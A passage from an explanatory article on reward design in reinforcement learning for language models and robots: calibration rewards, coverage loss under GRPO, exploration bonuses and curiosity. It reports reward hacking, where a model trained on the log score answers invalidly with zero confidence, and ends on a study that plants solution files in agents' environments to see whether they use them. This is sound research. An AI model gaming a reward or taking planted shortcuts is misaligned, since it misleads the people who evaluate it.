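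**reward = a − (q − a)²**

A right answer with confidence q earns 1 − (1 − q)², and a wrong one earns −q². If the answer is right with probability p, the expected reward is

**p × [1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p) × q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)²**

The last term is zero only when q equals p, so the model earns the most, p² on average, by stating its true chance of being right. Because p² rises with p, the model should also choose the answer most likely to be right. For the 30% guess, claiming certainty earns −0.40 on average, while stating 0.3 earns +0.09.

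Guessing therefore still scores better than not answering. RLCR trains a model to state its confidence in a guess instead of withholding it, so users can set their own threshold for which answers to trust.

The logarithmic score also favours stating the true probability, but its penalties have no limit, so it can favour deliberately wrong answers over honest ones. An honest answer with a 30% chance of being correct earns 0.30 − 0.61 = −0.31 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 earns 0. Damani and colleagues tested this on a guessing task with five options. The model trained with the logarithmic score gave an invalid answer with zero confidence nearly every time, so it had perfect calibration and zero accuracy. The Brier version reached 34.4% accuracy with an ECE of 0.02. On ordinary questions, the logarithmic version did not collapse in this way, though it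 did slightly worse than the Brier version.

### Results on questions with missing evidence

The main experiment trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. The researchers removed one of the two needed paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third, so the model often had good reason to be unsure. On the standard version, with both paragraphs present, accuracy was 62.1% for RLCR and 63.0% for accuracy-only training. RLCR had an ECE of 0.03 and an AUROC of 0.69, compared with 0.37 and 0.50 for accuracy-only training. The accuracy-trained model almost always stated a confidence above 0.9.

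Training on mathematics gave a similar result, with accuracies of 72.7% and 72.9% and an ECE of 0.10 against 0.26.

The comparison isn't quite even, because only RLCR trains the model to write a confidence number. To check how much this mattered, the team gave the accuracy-only model RLCR's prompt, which asks for an analysis of possible mistakes before the number. Its ECE on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. RLCR without the analysis still had an ECE of 0.09, so most of the improvement came from the reward.

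Developers who prefer to train on accuracy alone can train a second model to judge the first model's solutions, as Damani and colleagues did. On mathematics, the second model matched RLCR's ECE of 0.10 and separated right from wrong answers better, with an AUROC of 0.78 against 0.67. The solutions evidently contained enough information for another model to spot many of the errors. However, this approach requires training and running a second large model, and the second model's calibration was worse than RLCR's on tasks outside the training data.

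### Training a model to abstain

A simpler reward gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and a value in between for "I don't know". If that value is 0.5, this is the threshold rule at 50% on a different scale. In the MIT experiment, the model trained with this reward reached 62.1% accuracy on HotpotQA, but its ECE was 0.31, far worse than with RLCR. However, the test did not let the model abstain, so it measured a skill the model had not been trained in.

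Damani and colleagues also warn that rewarding abstention can suppress exploration. A group of eight with one right answer, six wrong ones and one abstention has a mean reward of about 0.19. The abstention's reward is higher than that, so GRPO makes abstaining more likely. If the model comes to abstain 90% of the time on a problem that it solves in 10% of its real attempts, only 8% of groups will contain a correct answer, compared with 57% if it always tried. If it abstains all eight times, it learns nothing from the problem. An abstention reward is therefore better suited to a model whose abilities are settled than to one that is still learning.

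### The accuracy cost, and attempts to remove it

RLCR cost little accuracy in the original experiments, but two studies in 2026 found larger losses in some settings. One was the Qwen3-8B study. In the other, Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, reran the method on three models. Each row below compares RLCR with accuracy-only training:

| Study and test | Accuracy, accuracy-only | Accuracy, RLCR | ECE, accuracy-only | ECE, RLCR |
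|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues, HotpotQA | 63.0% | 62.1% | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| Damani and colleagues, mathematics | 72.9% | 72.7% | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| Ma and colleagues, mathematics (written confidence) | 57.4% | 56.5% | 0.37 | 0.14 |
| Ma and colleagues, LiveCodeBench v5 (code) | 32.0% | 26.7% | 0.39 | 0.23 |
| Lee and Lee, mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B | 56.9% | 54.8% | 0.40 | 0.22 |
| Lee and Lee, mathematics, Qwen3-8B | 66.6% | 66.0% | 0.32 | 0.16 |
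| Lee and Lee, mathematics, Llama-8B | 59.5% | 52.1% | 0.35 | 0.29 |

ECE improved in every row, while accuracy fell by anywhere from almost nothing to seven points. Part of that loss may come from requiring the model to write a confidence number. In the Qwen3-8B study, the GRPO model scored 60.4% without this requirement and 57.4% with it, so most of its lead over RLCR disappears when the requirement applies to both.

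The losses in that study were on the hardest tests. When both models stated their confidence in writing, RLCR was ahead on the three easier benchmarks by 1.6 to 3.0 points, but behind on AIME 2024 (32.8% against 40.0%) and AIME 2025 (24.1% against 28.3%). The reward formula suggests one reason. If a right and a wrong answer have the same stated confidence q, their rewards differ by [1 − (1 − q)²] + q² = 2q. At q = 0.5 the difference is 1, as in ordinary accuracy training, but at q = 0.05 it is only 0.1. An honest model would therefore get only weak reinforcement for its rare correct answers to a hard problem. GRPO can cancel this effect by dividing by the standard deviation, but the original RLCR recipe omits that step. None of these papers tests this explanation, and the pattern could be noise because each year's AIME has only 30 problems.

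Ma and colleagues blame a conflict between the two goals during training. Suppose a model is overconfident, and its confident answers are right more often than its other answers. An update that makes those confident answers more likely also raises the model's average confidence, which was already too high. The proof that RLCR favours both accuracy and honesty applies to the best possible policy, so the two goals can still interfere with each other during training.

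Their fix is to use the accuracy reward to train only the reasoning and answer tokens, and to give the confidence tokens a separate reward for closeness to a target. The target combines the answer's own correctness with the success rate of its group. This version reached 60.8% accuracy on the five mathematics benchmarks, level with plain GRPO, and an ECE of 0.128. Without this separation, accuracy fell to 57.3% and ECE rose to 0.258.

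The confidence reward doesn't always favour honest confidence, though, because it penalises the absolute distance from the target instead of its square. Suppose a quarter of the answers in a group are right and the two parts of the target have equal weight. The target is then 0.625 for right answers and 0.125 for wrong ones. A model that can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones earns the most reward by stating a confidence of 0.125, half its true chance of being right. The good results suggest that this matters little in practice, but the method lacks RLCR's guarantee.

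Lee and Lee keep the RLCR reward and have the model also state its confidence in its reasoning. If the answer is right, the model is penalized for any gap between the two confidences. If the answer is wrong, it is penalized for having trusted the reasoning. Accuracy recovered to 56.5% on Qwen2.5-7B, close to the 56.9% of accuracy-only training, and ECE improved further to 0.18. On Llama-8B, accuracy recovered only part of the loss, reaching 56.7%. The added penalties also favour some understatement. With both weighted at 1, a model with an even chance of being right does best by stating a confidence of 0.4. This may help offset the usual overconfidence, but it means the reward no longer favours stating the true probability.

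### What each remedy changes

The perplexity bonus changes which texts the model is likely to produce, while the calibration reward mainly changes the confidence it reports in them. A model trained with the bonus could still be poorly calibrated if it produced varied solutions that were all wrong and reported 95% confidence in each. A model trained with RLCR could repeat one wrong answer in every attempt, which is poor coverage, even if it correctly gave that answer a 5% chance of being right.

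None of these four teams compared the two remedies directly. Dai and colleagues compared their bonus only with plain GRPO and PPO, and none of the three papers on calibration rewards used a curiosity bonus as a baseline. Their figures can't be compared across papers either, because the models, training data and measures of confidence differ. So far, the evidence for reducing confident errors is stronger for RLCR than for the bonus, because three teams have found that RLCR improves standard calibration measures on test questions. There is some evidence that the bonus helps models solve more problems, which the RLCR experiments didn't measure with pass@k.

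Developers could combine the two, but adding one formula to the other would nearly eliminate exploration on the problems where the model has most to discover. The bonus is capped at a third of the size of the ordinary reward, and under RLCR that reward is close to zero when the model is honestly unsure. A wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0.1 earns −0.01, so its bonus could be at most about 0.003. A right answer at that confidence could gain only 0.06.

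## Correct answers that accuracy training makes unreachable

A model can become more accurate and still lose the ability to solve some problems. Yue and colleagues found this in 2025 by giving RLVR models and their base models many attempts at the same problems. The trained models solved more problems on the first attempt, but the base models caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook them. Zhou calls this reversal "pass@k inversion". On the Minerva benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version at 128 attempts.

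Accuracy rose because more problems had a success rate near 100% after training, even though more also had a rate of zero. Fewer had a low rate, such as 10% or 20%. On AIME 2024, the base model could also solve nearly all the problems that the trained model solved. Yue and colleagues also took 16 of the trained model's solutions to each of two AIME problems and found that the base model was about as likely to write them as its own most typical solutions. Two problems are weak evidence that all the trained models' reasoning was already in the base models, but the coverage results don't depend on this test.

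More correct answers became unreachable as training continued. In one run, accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 steadily fell. Six different RL algorithms gave similar results. Sampling 32 rollouts per problem instead of eight raised pass@k slightly, but the base model still scored higher. A weak drift penalty left pass@1 about the same and made pass@128 much worse. In Dymetman's formula, a drift penalty protects rare correct answers, so real training evidently falls well short of the formula's ideal.

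### What later studies found

In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison on five models from the Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek families. Ordinary RLVR lowered the models' average pass@256 on three mathematics benchmarks by 0.5 points. This supports Yue and colleagues' claim that RLVR adds little coverage, but it is much weaker evidence that RLVR destroys coverage.

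Some apparent reversals may come from the way researchers test. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (2026) argues that evidence for a reversal must show, on the same problems, that the trained model is significantly ahead at some small number of attempts and significantly behind at a larger one. A tight limit on answer length can also create or hide a reversal, because base models tend to write longer, less disciplined solutions and so have more of their answers cut off. Wen and colleagues found that lucky guesses can distort the comparison in the base model's favour.

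Other evidence suggests that RLVR can add coverage. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable during training, but other problems became unsolvable, which increasingly offset the gain. The test needs a control, because a second run of the base model would also solve some problems that its first 256 attempts missed. Zhai and colleagues' search agents and *AUXSPEC* also gained coverage without a novelty bonus.

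Theorists disagree too. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) claims in its subtitle that every gain in pass@1 lowers pass@k. It cites Liu and colleagues for the opposite view, that prolonged training expands coverage and keeps the trained model ahead. *AUXSPEC* improved with both eight and 256 attempts, so if there is always a loss, it isn't always visible at the numbers of attempts researchers use.

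The reversal is therefore common but not inevitable. Total coverage often barely changes, which can mean that nothing has changed or that gains on some problems have offset losses on others.

### How a rare correct answer disappears

Zhou explains the losses with a simplified model of a single problem. The base model has two ways of responding, one that always leads to a correct answer and one that never does. Its success rate is w, the probability that it responds the correct way. Ideal training would strengthen the correct way whenever w is above zero, so the losses must come from the small number of rollouts that real training uses.

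Suppose w is 1%. With 256 attempts, the base model has a 1 − 0.99^256 ≈ 92% chance of finding a correct answer, so pass@256 counts the problem as almost solved. But a training group of eight attempts has a 0.99^8 ≈ 92% chance of containing no correct answer.

A group can produce four patterns of reward, and the model's success rate determines how often each one occurs:

| Correct answers out of 8 | Effect of GRPO on this problem | w = 1% | w = 10% | w = 50% | w = 90% |
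|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No direct update | 92.3% | 43.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| One | Strengthens the lone correct answer | 7.5% | 38.3% | 3.1% | 0.0% |
| Two to seven | Strengthens several correct answers | 0.3% | 18.7% | 96.1% | 57.0% |
| Eight | No direct update | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 43.0% |

An all-wrong group on the 1% problem contributes no update, so it doesn't reward the wrong route. But all problems share the same model parameters, and updates on easier problems make the model more strongly favor the approaches that work on them. If these updates happen to make the rare route less likely, the all-wrong groups do nothing to counteract this.

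Suppose that training on other problems halves the rare route's probability between visits to this problem. The chance that any group ever contains a correct answer is then about 15%. If the probability had stayed at 1%, ten visits would have given a 55% chance. After seven halvings, even 256 attempts would have only about a 2% chance of including a correct answer.

In the extreme version of Zhou's model, training raises every success rate above some threshold to 100% and lowers every rate below it to 0%. With ten problems, five at 50% and five at 1%, and a threshold between those rates, the base model has an accuracy (pass@1) of 25.5% and a coverage (pass@256) of about 96%. After training, it always solves the five easier problems and never solves the five harder ones, so accuracy nearly doubles to 50% and coverage falls by almost half, also to 50%.

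Zhou doesn't claim that GRPO must behave this way, and didn't track individual answers as they disappeared during training. The model predicts that coverage losses will be concentrated on problems the base model rarely solves.

### What anchoring to the base model saved

To test the prediction, Zhou trained Qwen2.5-7B on Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level problems, with three random seeds per method. The alternative to plain GRPO, called Per-Problem Base Anchoring, treats risky problems differently:

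1. Sample eight answers to each training problem from the frozen base model.
2. If at least one is correct, train on the problem with GRPO as usual.
3. If all eight are wrong, drop the GRPO update for that problem and instead penalise the model for drifting from the base model's responses to it.
4. Repeat the sampling every 100 training steps.

This protects a problem 92% of the time if its success rate is 1%, and 43% of the time if its success rate is 10%. Overall, it protected about 70% of the training problems, and the extra sampling increased the number of rollouts by only 1%.

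| Omni-MATH test problems | Pass@1 | Pass@16 | Pass@64 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.2% | 39.2% | 57.8% | 69.1% |
| GRPO | 25.1% | 49.6% | 60.8% | 68.3% |
| GRPO with anchoring | 29.0% | 58.0% | 67.9% | 73.0% |

The overall reversal under plain GRPO was 0.8 points, which is within the variation between runs. There was no reversal on MATH500, an easier benchmark, where GRPO raised pass@256 from 96.2% to 97.2%.

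The losses appeared when Zhou sorted a separate set of 3,000 problems by how often the base model solved them. On boundary problems, which the base model solved about 0.2% to 10% of the time, GRPO lowered pass@256 by 39 points on average (36 to 42 across the three seeds). With anchoring, pass@256 rose by about 2 points. The GRPO-trained model failed on an average of 654 boundary problems that the base model had solved, while the anchored version failed on 91.

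These counts conflict with another table in the paper, which lists 201 GRPO losses over all 3,000 problems, fewer than the counts give for the boundary class alone. The paper doesn't explain the difference. The effect had the same direction in every seed, but its size is uncertain.

Zhou also ran several simpler remedies once each:

| Method | Pass@1 | Pass@256 | Change in pass@256 on boundary problems |
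|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 25.0% | 68.4% | −39 points |
| Drift penalty on every problem | 23.8% | 70.3% | −18 |
| Entropy bonus | 22.9% | 70.8% | −13 |
| Anchoring a random 70% of problems | 22.4% | 69.7% | −24 |
| Leaving out the risky problems | 26.7% | 70.5% | −12 |
| Anchoring the risky problems | 28.8% | 73.2% | +2 |

Leaving out the risky problems gave nearly half of anchoring's improvement in both pass@1 and pass@256, so much of the benefit may come from not running GRPO on problems that offer little to learn from. The random version did worse than either, which suggests that the choice of problems matters.

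Zhou wrote the paper alone for a workshop at ECCV, a computer-vision conference. The paper tests one model on two mathematics benchmarks, and its results need independent replication because of the conflicting counts. The mechanism is plausible even without these results, because any method that learns only from sampled successes can miss rare correct answers when it samples in small groups.

### Do exploration rewards restore coverage?

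Anchoring preserves the base model's abilities but doesn't reward anything new. Two other studies from 2026 compared training with an exploration reward to matched training without one.

Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026), in *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on logic puzzles and tested it on mathematics. The model first learned from another model's correct puzzle solutions. The team then ran reinforcement learning twice from that checkpoint, once with a reward for correct and partly correct puzzle solutions and once with a novelty bonus added to that reward.

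The bonus measures how surprising a solution is to a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning. Because the copy never changes, a solution doesn't stop counting as novel just because the model has learned it. A typical solution runs to about 25,000 tokens, nearly all of them predictable, so the score averages only the 100 most surprising tokens. It is then compared with the scores of other correct answers to the same puzzle:

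**bonus = 0.1 × (score − mean score of correct answers) / standard deviation of those scores**

The team limits the fraction to between −2 and 2, and wrong answers get no bonus. If four correct answers score 2, 2, 2 and 4, the unusual one gains about 0.17 and each of the others loses about 0.06. A lone correct answer gains nothing because there is nothing to compare it with. The bonus therefore protects variety among several correct methods but gives no extra reward to the rare successes Zhou describes.

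Xu, Chen and Chen (2026), in *How You Begin is How You Reason*, leave the model's own parameters alone. Their method, IMAX, trains short prefixes, which are lists of numbers placed before the question that steer how the model responds. One prefix starts out as an instruction to write equations, for example, and another as an instruction to split the problem into cases. A small classifier reads each answer and guesses which prefix produced it. The reward is

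**correctness + 0.01 × ln(probability the classifier gives to the true prefix)**

With two prefixes, an answer loses about 0.007 in reward if the classifier gives a 50% chance to the prefix that produced it, and nothing if the classifier identifies that prefix with certainty. The reward is therefore higher when the prefixes lead to recognisably different solutions, whether right or wrong. Deleting the prefix restores the original model, so no correct answer is permanently lost.

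The table's IMAX rows are for Qwen3-4B. In these rows, "before RL" means the base model without prefixes, and "accuracy-only" means prefixes trained with GRPO without the classifier reward.

| Study and test | Before RL | Accuracy-only | With exploration reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maniparambil and colleagues, OlymMATH-Hard, pass@1 | 2.7% | 2.8% | 3.2% |
| Maniparambil and colleagues, OlymMATH-Hard, pass@32 | 23.0% | 29.0% | 36.0% |
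| Maniparambil and colleagues, AIME 2025, pass@32 | 73.1% | 75.4% | 76.7% |
| Maniparambil and colleagues, OlymMATH-Easy, pass@32 | 72.0% | 73.0% | 71.0% |
| Xu and colleagues, MATH-500, pass@4 | 52.0% | 57.6% | 69.2% |
| Xu and colleagues, Minerva, pass@4 | 22.4% | 21.7% | 23.9% |
| Xu and colleagues, AMC, pass@4 | 54.1% | 70.6% | 71.1% |

The novelty bonus had its largest effect on the hardest test. Both trained versions solved the same 20 of the 100 OlymMATH-Hard problems. The version with the bonus solved another 16, and the accuracy-trained version solved a different 9. If the two were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 16 to 9 would occur about 23% of the time. These results come from the checkpoint where the bonus run's mathematics results peaked, so they may overstate the bonus's benefit. Effects on the training puzzles at that checkpoint were mixed. The version with the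 bonus was less accurate on one type of puzzle (46.0% versus 79.5%) and more accurate on another (66.7% versus 53.5%).

Maniparambil and colleagues also looked for the behaviour that produced the gain. Accuracy-only training reduced passages in which the model proposed a hypothesis from 2.0 to 0.6 per solution, and backtracking from 0.41 to 0.08. The bonus restored backtracking to its earlier level and hypotheses to about 60% of their earlier level. This fits the idea that accuracy training removes ways of recovering from a bad start, but such recovery doesn't explain most of the new successes. On the 16 problems that only the bonus version solved, just 3 of its 24 successful attempts contained the recovery patterns the team looked for.

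Better coverage explains only part of IMAX's large gain on MATH-500, because average accuracy on single attempts rose too, from 43.5% to 50.5%. Training the whole model with ordinary GRPO also reached 69.2% at four attempts. In Xu and colleagues' plot, IMAX overtakes full GRPO beyond four attempts and stays above the base model. The advantage was less consistent elsewhere. For example, with DAPO as the training algorithm, the classifier reward lowered pass@4 on AMC from 69.1% to 65.0%.

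In both studies, accuracy-only training had raised coverage or left it about the same, so the exploration rewards had little lost coverage to restore. The gains in these studies, like Dai and colleagues' higher pass@16 with a perplexity bonus, show that such rewards can add coverage. Zhou's entropy bonus cut the boundary loss from 39 points to 13, which is more direct evidence that they can preserve coverage, but that result comes from a single run.

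### Keeping old solutions and finding new ones

A higher pass@k can mean that training preserved the base model's rare solutions, made them more common, or found solutions the base model didn't have. Anchoring can raise coverage without finding anything new. A problem with a base success rate of 0.5% has a 72% chance of being solved within 256 attempts. If training raises the rate to 5%, the chance is nearly 100%, so measured coverage goes up even though the base model could already solve the problem. This may explain why Zhou's anchored model beat the base model's pass@256 by almost four points. On problems outside the base model's reach, both GRPO and anchoring found almost no correct answers.

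The same caution applies to the 16 problems solved only with the novelty bonus, because 32 failed attempts don't prove that a solution was absent.

The clearest way to add solutions is to take them from outside the model. Yue and colleagues found that a 7-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning had a higher pass@k than its base model at every number of attempts they tested. Cai and colleagues used much less outside help. In each of three rounds, they sampled 256 answers per problem to find problems near the edge of the model's ability, and had a teacher model write solutions to 20 of them. They trained the model on those solutions and then ran ordinary GRPO. Average pass@256 rose by 9.8 points over the base models. The teacher's examples gave GRPO some successes to reinforce on problems where it previously had none.

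Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Boosting LLM Exploration via Weak-Model Guidance in RLVR*, use a weaker model instead of a stronger one. In 20% of training cases, the model being trained must continue a solution started by a small model from another family. The opening may be poor, but it leads the model away from the solutions it usually produces, and the reward still depends only on the final answer. Shen and colleagues report that this helps more as the number of attempts grows. Like Cai and colleagues' method, it changes which solutions the model encounters without adding a reward for novelty.

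### Rewarding the best of k attempts

Developers can also train directly for pass@k. Instead of rewarding each answer separately, this objective rewards a set of k attempts for the best answer in it. For graded rewards it is called max@k, and Takashiro and colleagues show how to divide the credit. An answer counts only for what it adds to the others:

**credit = average of max(0, answer's reward − best reward among k − 1 other attempts)**

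With right-or-wrong scoring and k attempts per problem, a correct answer gets credit only when all the other attempts fail. If the model's success rate is p, a correct answer's average credit is (1 − p)^(k−1). With k = 8, that is 0.93 on a problem with a 1% success rate but less than 0.01 on one with a 50% rate. Training then pushes the model towards each answer with a strength of k times that answer's credit.

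Raw credit is never negative, so chance differences in which answers get sampled make the updates noisy. Takashiro and colleagues' version, MaxPO, therefore subtracts a baseline. For each answer it calculates the average best score in sets of k that include the answer, then subtracts the average best score in sets of k drawn from the rest of the group. The table compares this for k = 2 with the same calculation for single answers, leaving out constant factors:

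| Correct answers out of 8 | Single: correct answer | Single: wrong answer | Best of two: correct answer | Best of two: wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none present | 0 | none present | 0 |
| 1 | +1.00 | −0.14 | +1.00 | −0.14 |
| 2 | +0.86 | −0.29 | +0.71 | −0.24 |
| 4 | +0.57 | −0.57 | +0.29 | −0.29 |
| 6 | +0.29 | −0.86 | +0.05 | −0.14 |
| 7 | +0.14 | −1.00 | 0 | 0 |

Both objectives give full credit to a lone success, but the best-of-two objective updates the model much less on problems it usually solves. When seven of eight answers are correct, any pair contains a correct one, so there is nothing to improve. If Zhou is right that updates on easier problems erase rare solutions to other problems, weakening those updates should help preserve coverage.

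Takashiro and colleagues trained two models with k = 2 and tested them on five mathematics benchmarks. GRPO was competitive with very few attempts, but MaxPO did better with moderate and large numbers of attempts. MaxPO also beat Cheng and colleagues' entropy method. Compared with an earlier method that uses the raw credit without the baseline, MaxPO improved pass@256 by 5.2% on Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 2.4% on Llama-3.2-3B.

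Training on the best of k is still an accuracy objective, because the reward depends only on whether answers are correct, whatever methods they use. On a single problem, pass@k and accuracy are both highest when every attempt succeeds. The two objectives favour different problems when improving the model on one problem makes it worse on another. As the table's top row shows, rewarding the best of k also gives the model nothing to learn from when every answer in the group is wrong.

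## Errors on unfamiliar tasks and environments

Most of the mathematics and code tests use new problems of a familiar kind. Once deployed, a system also faces instructions and environments that differ from those in its training. An exploration reward might reduce errors in these cases, because a system that has tried more things may have learned more general rules. But developers give the reward only during training, so any benefit has to carry over to cases the system never explored.

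### Robots that practise a third of their commands

The most direct test comes from the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology (OIST). In *Curiosity-driven development of action and language in robots through self-exploration*, Tinker, Doya and Tani (2026) trained simulated robots with and without a curiosity reward and tested them on commands they had never practised. Each robot resembles a small truck crane, with two wheels, a jointed arm, a low-resolution camera and 16 touch sensors. Each command combines a verb, a colour and a shape, as in "watch red pillar" or "push left blue cone". Six verbs, six colours and five shapes make 180 possible commands. The robots practised 60 of them and were tested on the other 120.

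In each attempt, the robot has 30 steps to carry out a command, with the named object and one other in the arena. It earns the task reward only if it succeeds. A second voice names any goal the robot achieves, even if it differs from the command. A robot told to watch the red pillar that pushes a blue cone instead earns no task reward, but it can still learn from the second voice what "push" and "blue" mean.

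The full reward has three parts:

**total reward = task reward + η × information gain + α × randomness of movement**

The robot has a network that predicts its next sensations. Information gain here is the KL divergence between the network's probability distributions before and after a sensation, both of which are bell curves. If the curve keeps its width but its centre moves by one standard deviation, the gain is 0.5, while a shift of a tenth of a standard deviation gives only 0.005.

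The team compared three levels of curiosity. Robots with no curiosity had η set to zero for every sense. A middle group earned the bonus for vision, touch and the position of the arm, and a fully curious group also earned it for the voice that names achieved goals. Ten robots at each level trained for 60,000 rounds, each consisting of one new attempt and an update on 32 stored attempts. Success on unpractised commands rose with the level of curiosity:

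| Curiosity | Training rounds | Success on unpractised commands | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60,000 | 41.0% | 59.0% |
| None | 120,000 | 80.8% | 19.2% |
| Full | 60,000 | 85.1% | 14.9% |

At 60,000 rounds, the robots without curiosity made about four times as many errors on unfamiliar commands as those with it. Doubling their training removed most of the difference. The study is good evidence that curiosity speeds up learning, but weak evidence that it raises the level a robot can eventually reach. Tinker and colleagues draw the same conclusion and say curiosity is not strictly necessary. The remaining gap of 4.3 points is between robots with unequal amounts of training, and the table has no results for fully curious robots at 120,000 rounds, so it doesn't show where either group would level off.

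Learning speed still affects errors, because developers have to stop training at some point. An extra 60,000 attempts take little time in a simulator but could take months on a physical robot, and a developer who stopped at 60,000 would get a robot that fails on most new commands.

Two features of the design make it hard to apply the result to accuracy training in general. First, the robots without curiosity still earned the bonus for random movement, so no group trained on task reward alone. Second, the most effective curiosity bonus covered the voice that names goals, which speaks only when the robot achieves one. Curiosity about that voice therefore rewards completing tasks of any kind, which is much closer to the test than a general reward for novelty. As Tinker and colleagues describe it, the voice would also name combinations that never appear as commands, so the robots may have heard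 some of the 120 test phrases in training, though they never earned a reward for obeying one.

Variety in the training commands mattered at least as much as curiosity. In the study's preprint, Tinker, Doya and Tani (2025) also trained fully curious robots on a smaller vocabulary of 48 possible commands, and the robots again practised a third of them. These robots succeeded on 25% to 29% of the unpractised commands (the preprint gives both figures), compared with 41% for robots without curiosity that had the full vocabulary. A robot that has only pushed three shapes in four colours has less need to learn colour and shape separately.

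The predictive network also made a large difference. A conventional reinforcement-learning system without one succeeded almost 0% of the time when it trained on all six verbs, and about 59% of the time on unpractised commands when the task had only three easier verbs.

In OIST's *Curious robots mimic how children can learn to understand language*, Tinker says that the curious robots reach "what appears to be a genuine understanding of language" in half the time. The figures support the claim about time, but a test with 17 words can't show genuine understanding. The robots clearly did more than memorise, since they extended the practised commands to new combinations after mastering them. Halfway through training, they also kept knocking objects over, which no command required.

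### When a learned rule spreads too far

A learner that generalises can apply a rule where it doesn't hold. This mistake is called overgeneralisation, and a learner relying on memory avoids it. Young children often say "went" correctly at first, switch to "goed" after learning the "-ed" rule, and later return to "went". Their accuracy on irregular verbs therefore follows a U shape.

Tinker and colleagues created an artificial irregular verb by swapping the meanings of two commands. When the voice said "watch magenta pillar", the robot earned its reward for going near the green pole, and when the voice said "be near green pole", it earned the reward for watching the magenta pillar. All other commands kept their normal meanings. Ten robots trained for 60,000 rounds and ended with these average success rates:

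| Commands | Success |
|---|---|
| Practised | 83% |
| Unpractised | 74% |
| Swapped | 51% |

Success on the swapped commands varied widely around the average, from 5% for the worst robot to 90% for the best. Nine of the ten robots followed the U-shaped pattern. They had some early success, lost it, and then recovered to a higher level than before. None of the ten robots trained without the swaps showed this dip on the same two commands.

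The robots' internal representations changed in parallel. In one robot that the team examined closely, the network halfway through training grouped "watch magenta pillar" with the other "watch" commands, which matched its wording but not its meaning. By the end of training, the command was grouped with the "be near" commands.

This type of error is easy to miss in an average. If success on two commands out of 60 falls from 50% to 10%, the average drops by only 1.3 points, and progress on the other 58 can easily hide that drop. A robot that has overgeneralised will also make the same mistake on most attempts, so agreement between repeated attempts, which can be used to measure confidence elsewhere, would not reveal the error.

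The experiment can't show whether curiosity caused the recovery. Its only control group is the robots that trained without swapped commands, and the supplement reports no group that faced the swaps without curiosity. Curiosity might plausibly help a robot try something other than the literal command and discover what earns the reward, or it might speed up the learning of the general rule and so bring on the errors sooner. Curiosity evidently isn't needed for U-shaped learning, however. Tinker and colleagues point out that neural networks have shown this pattern since Rumelhart and McClelland's 1986 model of the English past tense, and they describe this kind of learning as driven by error correction.

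The swaps may also have hurt performance elsewhere. Robots in this experiment succeeded on 74% of unpractised commands, compared with 85.1% for fully curious robots in the main experiment. Two exceptions may have been enough to weaken the general rule.

### Networks that move on when learning slows

A study led by Francesco Poli at the University of Cambridge comes closer to the comparison needed here, between systems that are equally accurate on familiar tasks. According to Infobae's *La curiosidad puede contribuir a organizar la complejidad cerebral* (2026), the team first tracked the eyes of 275 babies aged 8 to 15 months while coloured shapes appeared on a screen in learnable patterns. When a baby's rate of learning fell below its own average, the baby tended to look away and find something else.

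Poli's team then built the same habit into thousands of artificial neural networks and trained them on 20 cognitive tasks. The most curious networks switched to another task whenever their learning rate fell below a threshold, while the least curious ones switched at random. According to IT之家's *研究发现：好奇心或驱动人类大脑形成复杂结构*, a Chinese news report on the study, all the networks mastered the training tasks, but the curious ones did clearly better on new tasks. Testing the networks only on the training tasks would have missed this difference.

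The study's abstract, reproduced in Bownds's (2026) blog post *Curiosity shapes brain-like architectures and functions*, calls this ability compositional generalisation, meaning that the networks could recombine what they had learned. Neither the abstract nor the two news reports give the size of the difference, so the result is better evidence that curiosity reduces errors than of how many it prevents.

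In the Chinese report, Alireza Modirshanechi of the University of Göttingen, who also worked on *Merits of Curiosity*, was not surprised that curiosity made learning more efficient, because it keeps a learner from wasting effort on tasks that are too easy or too hard. But he asked whether the less curious networks were just slower and would reach a similar structure given enough time. Poli replied that they had done equally well on the training tasks, so they weren't simply behind, and that he would expect longer training to change them little.

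That reply isn't fully convincing, because a network can finish learning its training tasks and still be improving on unfamiliar ones. The OIST robots succeeded on practised commands well before they succeeded on new ones. The robots without curiosity looked far worse at 60,000 rounds but had nearly caught up by 120,000. Only training Poli's less curious networks for longer would settle the question.

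Poli's networks used their learning progress to choose what to practise next. Unlike a curiosity bonus, this changed the training data rather than the score for any single answer. Much of the benefit might come from a better schedule of tasks. Researchers could check this by training a second network on the exact schedule that a curious network had chosen. If the second network generalised equally well, developers could reuse a good schedule and wouldn't need a curious learner.

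The networks also trained under a penalty for long connections, which imitates the resources that wiring takes up in a brain. The penalty alone didn't produce an especially complex structure, but together with curiosity it produced densely connected modules with links between them. This resemblance to the brain has received most of the attention, though Bownds cautions that reproducing selected properties of the brain doesn't show that infant brains develop by the same algorithm. The networks' performance on new tasks is more relevant to the question of errors.

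### Agents that see the answer and carry on

A language-model agent that repairs software or manages someone's email works in an environment it has never seen, where the most useful thing may be something it wasn't looking for. *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (Engländer, Althammer et al., 2026) uses the term "environmental curiosity" for the ability to recognise and investigate unexpected but relevant observations.

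They measured it by putting the complete solution where the agent could see it. In Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, and SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, they put a file named solution.sh in the agent's working directory. In AppWorld, where agents carry out everyday chores through simulated apps, the help page listed a command that "returns the complete solution to this task". Over ten attempts per task, they counted how often the solution appeared in the agent's view and how often the agent interacted with it, such as by opening the file.

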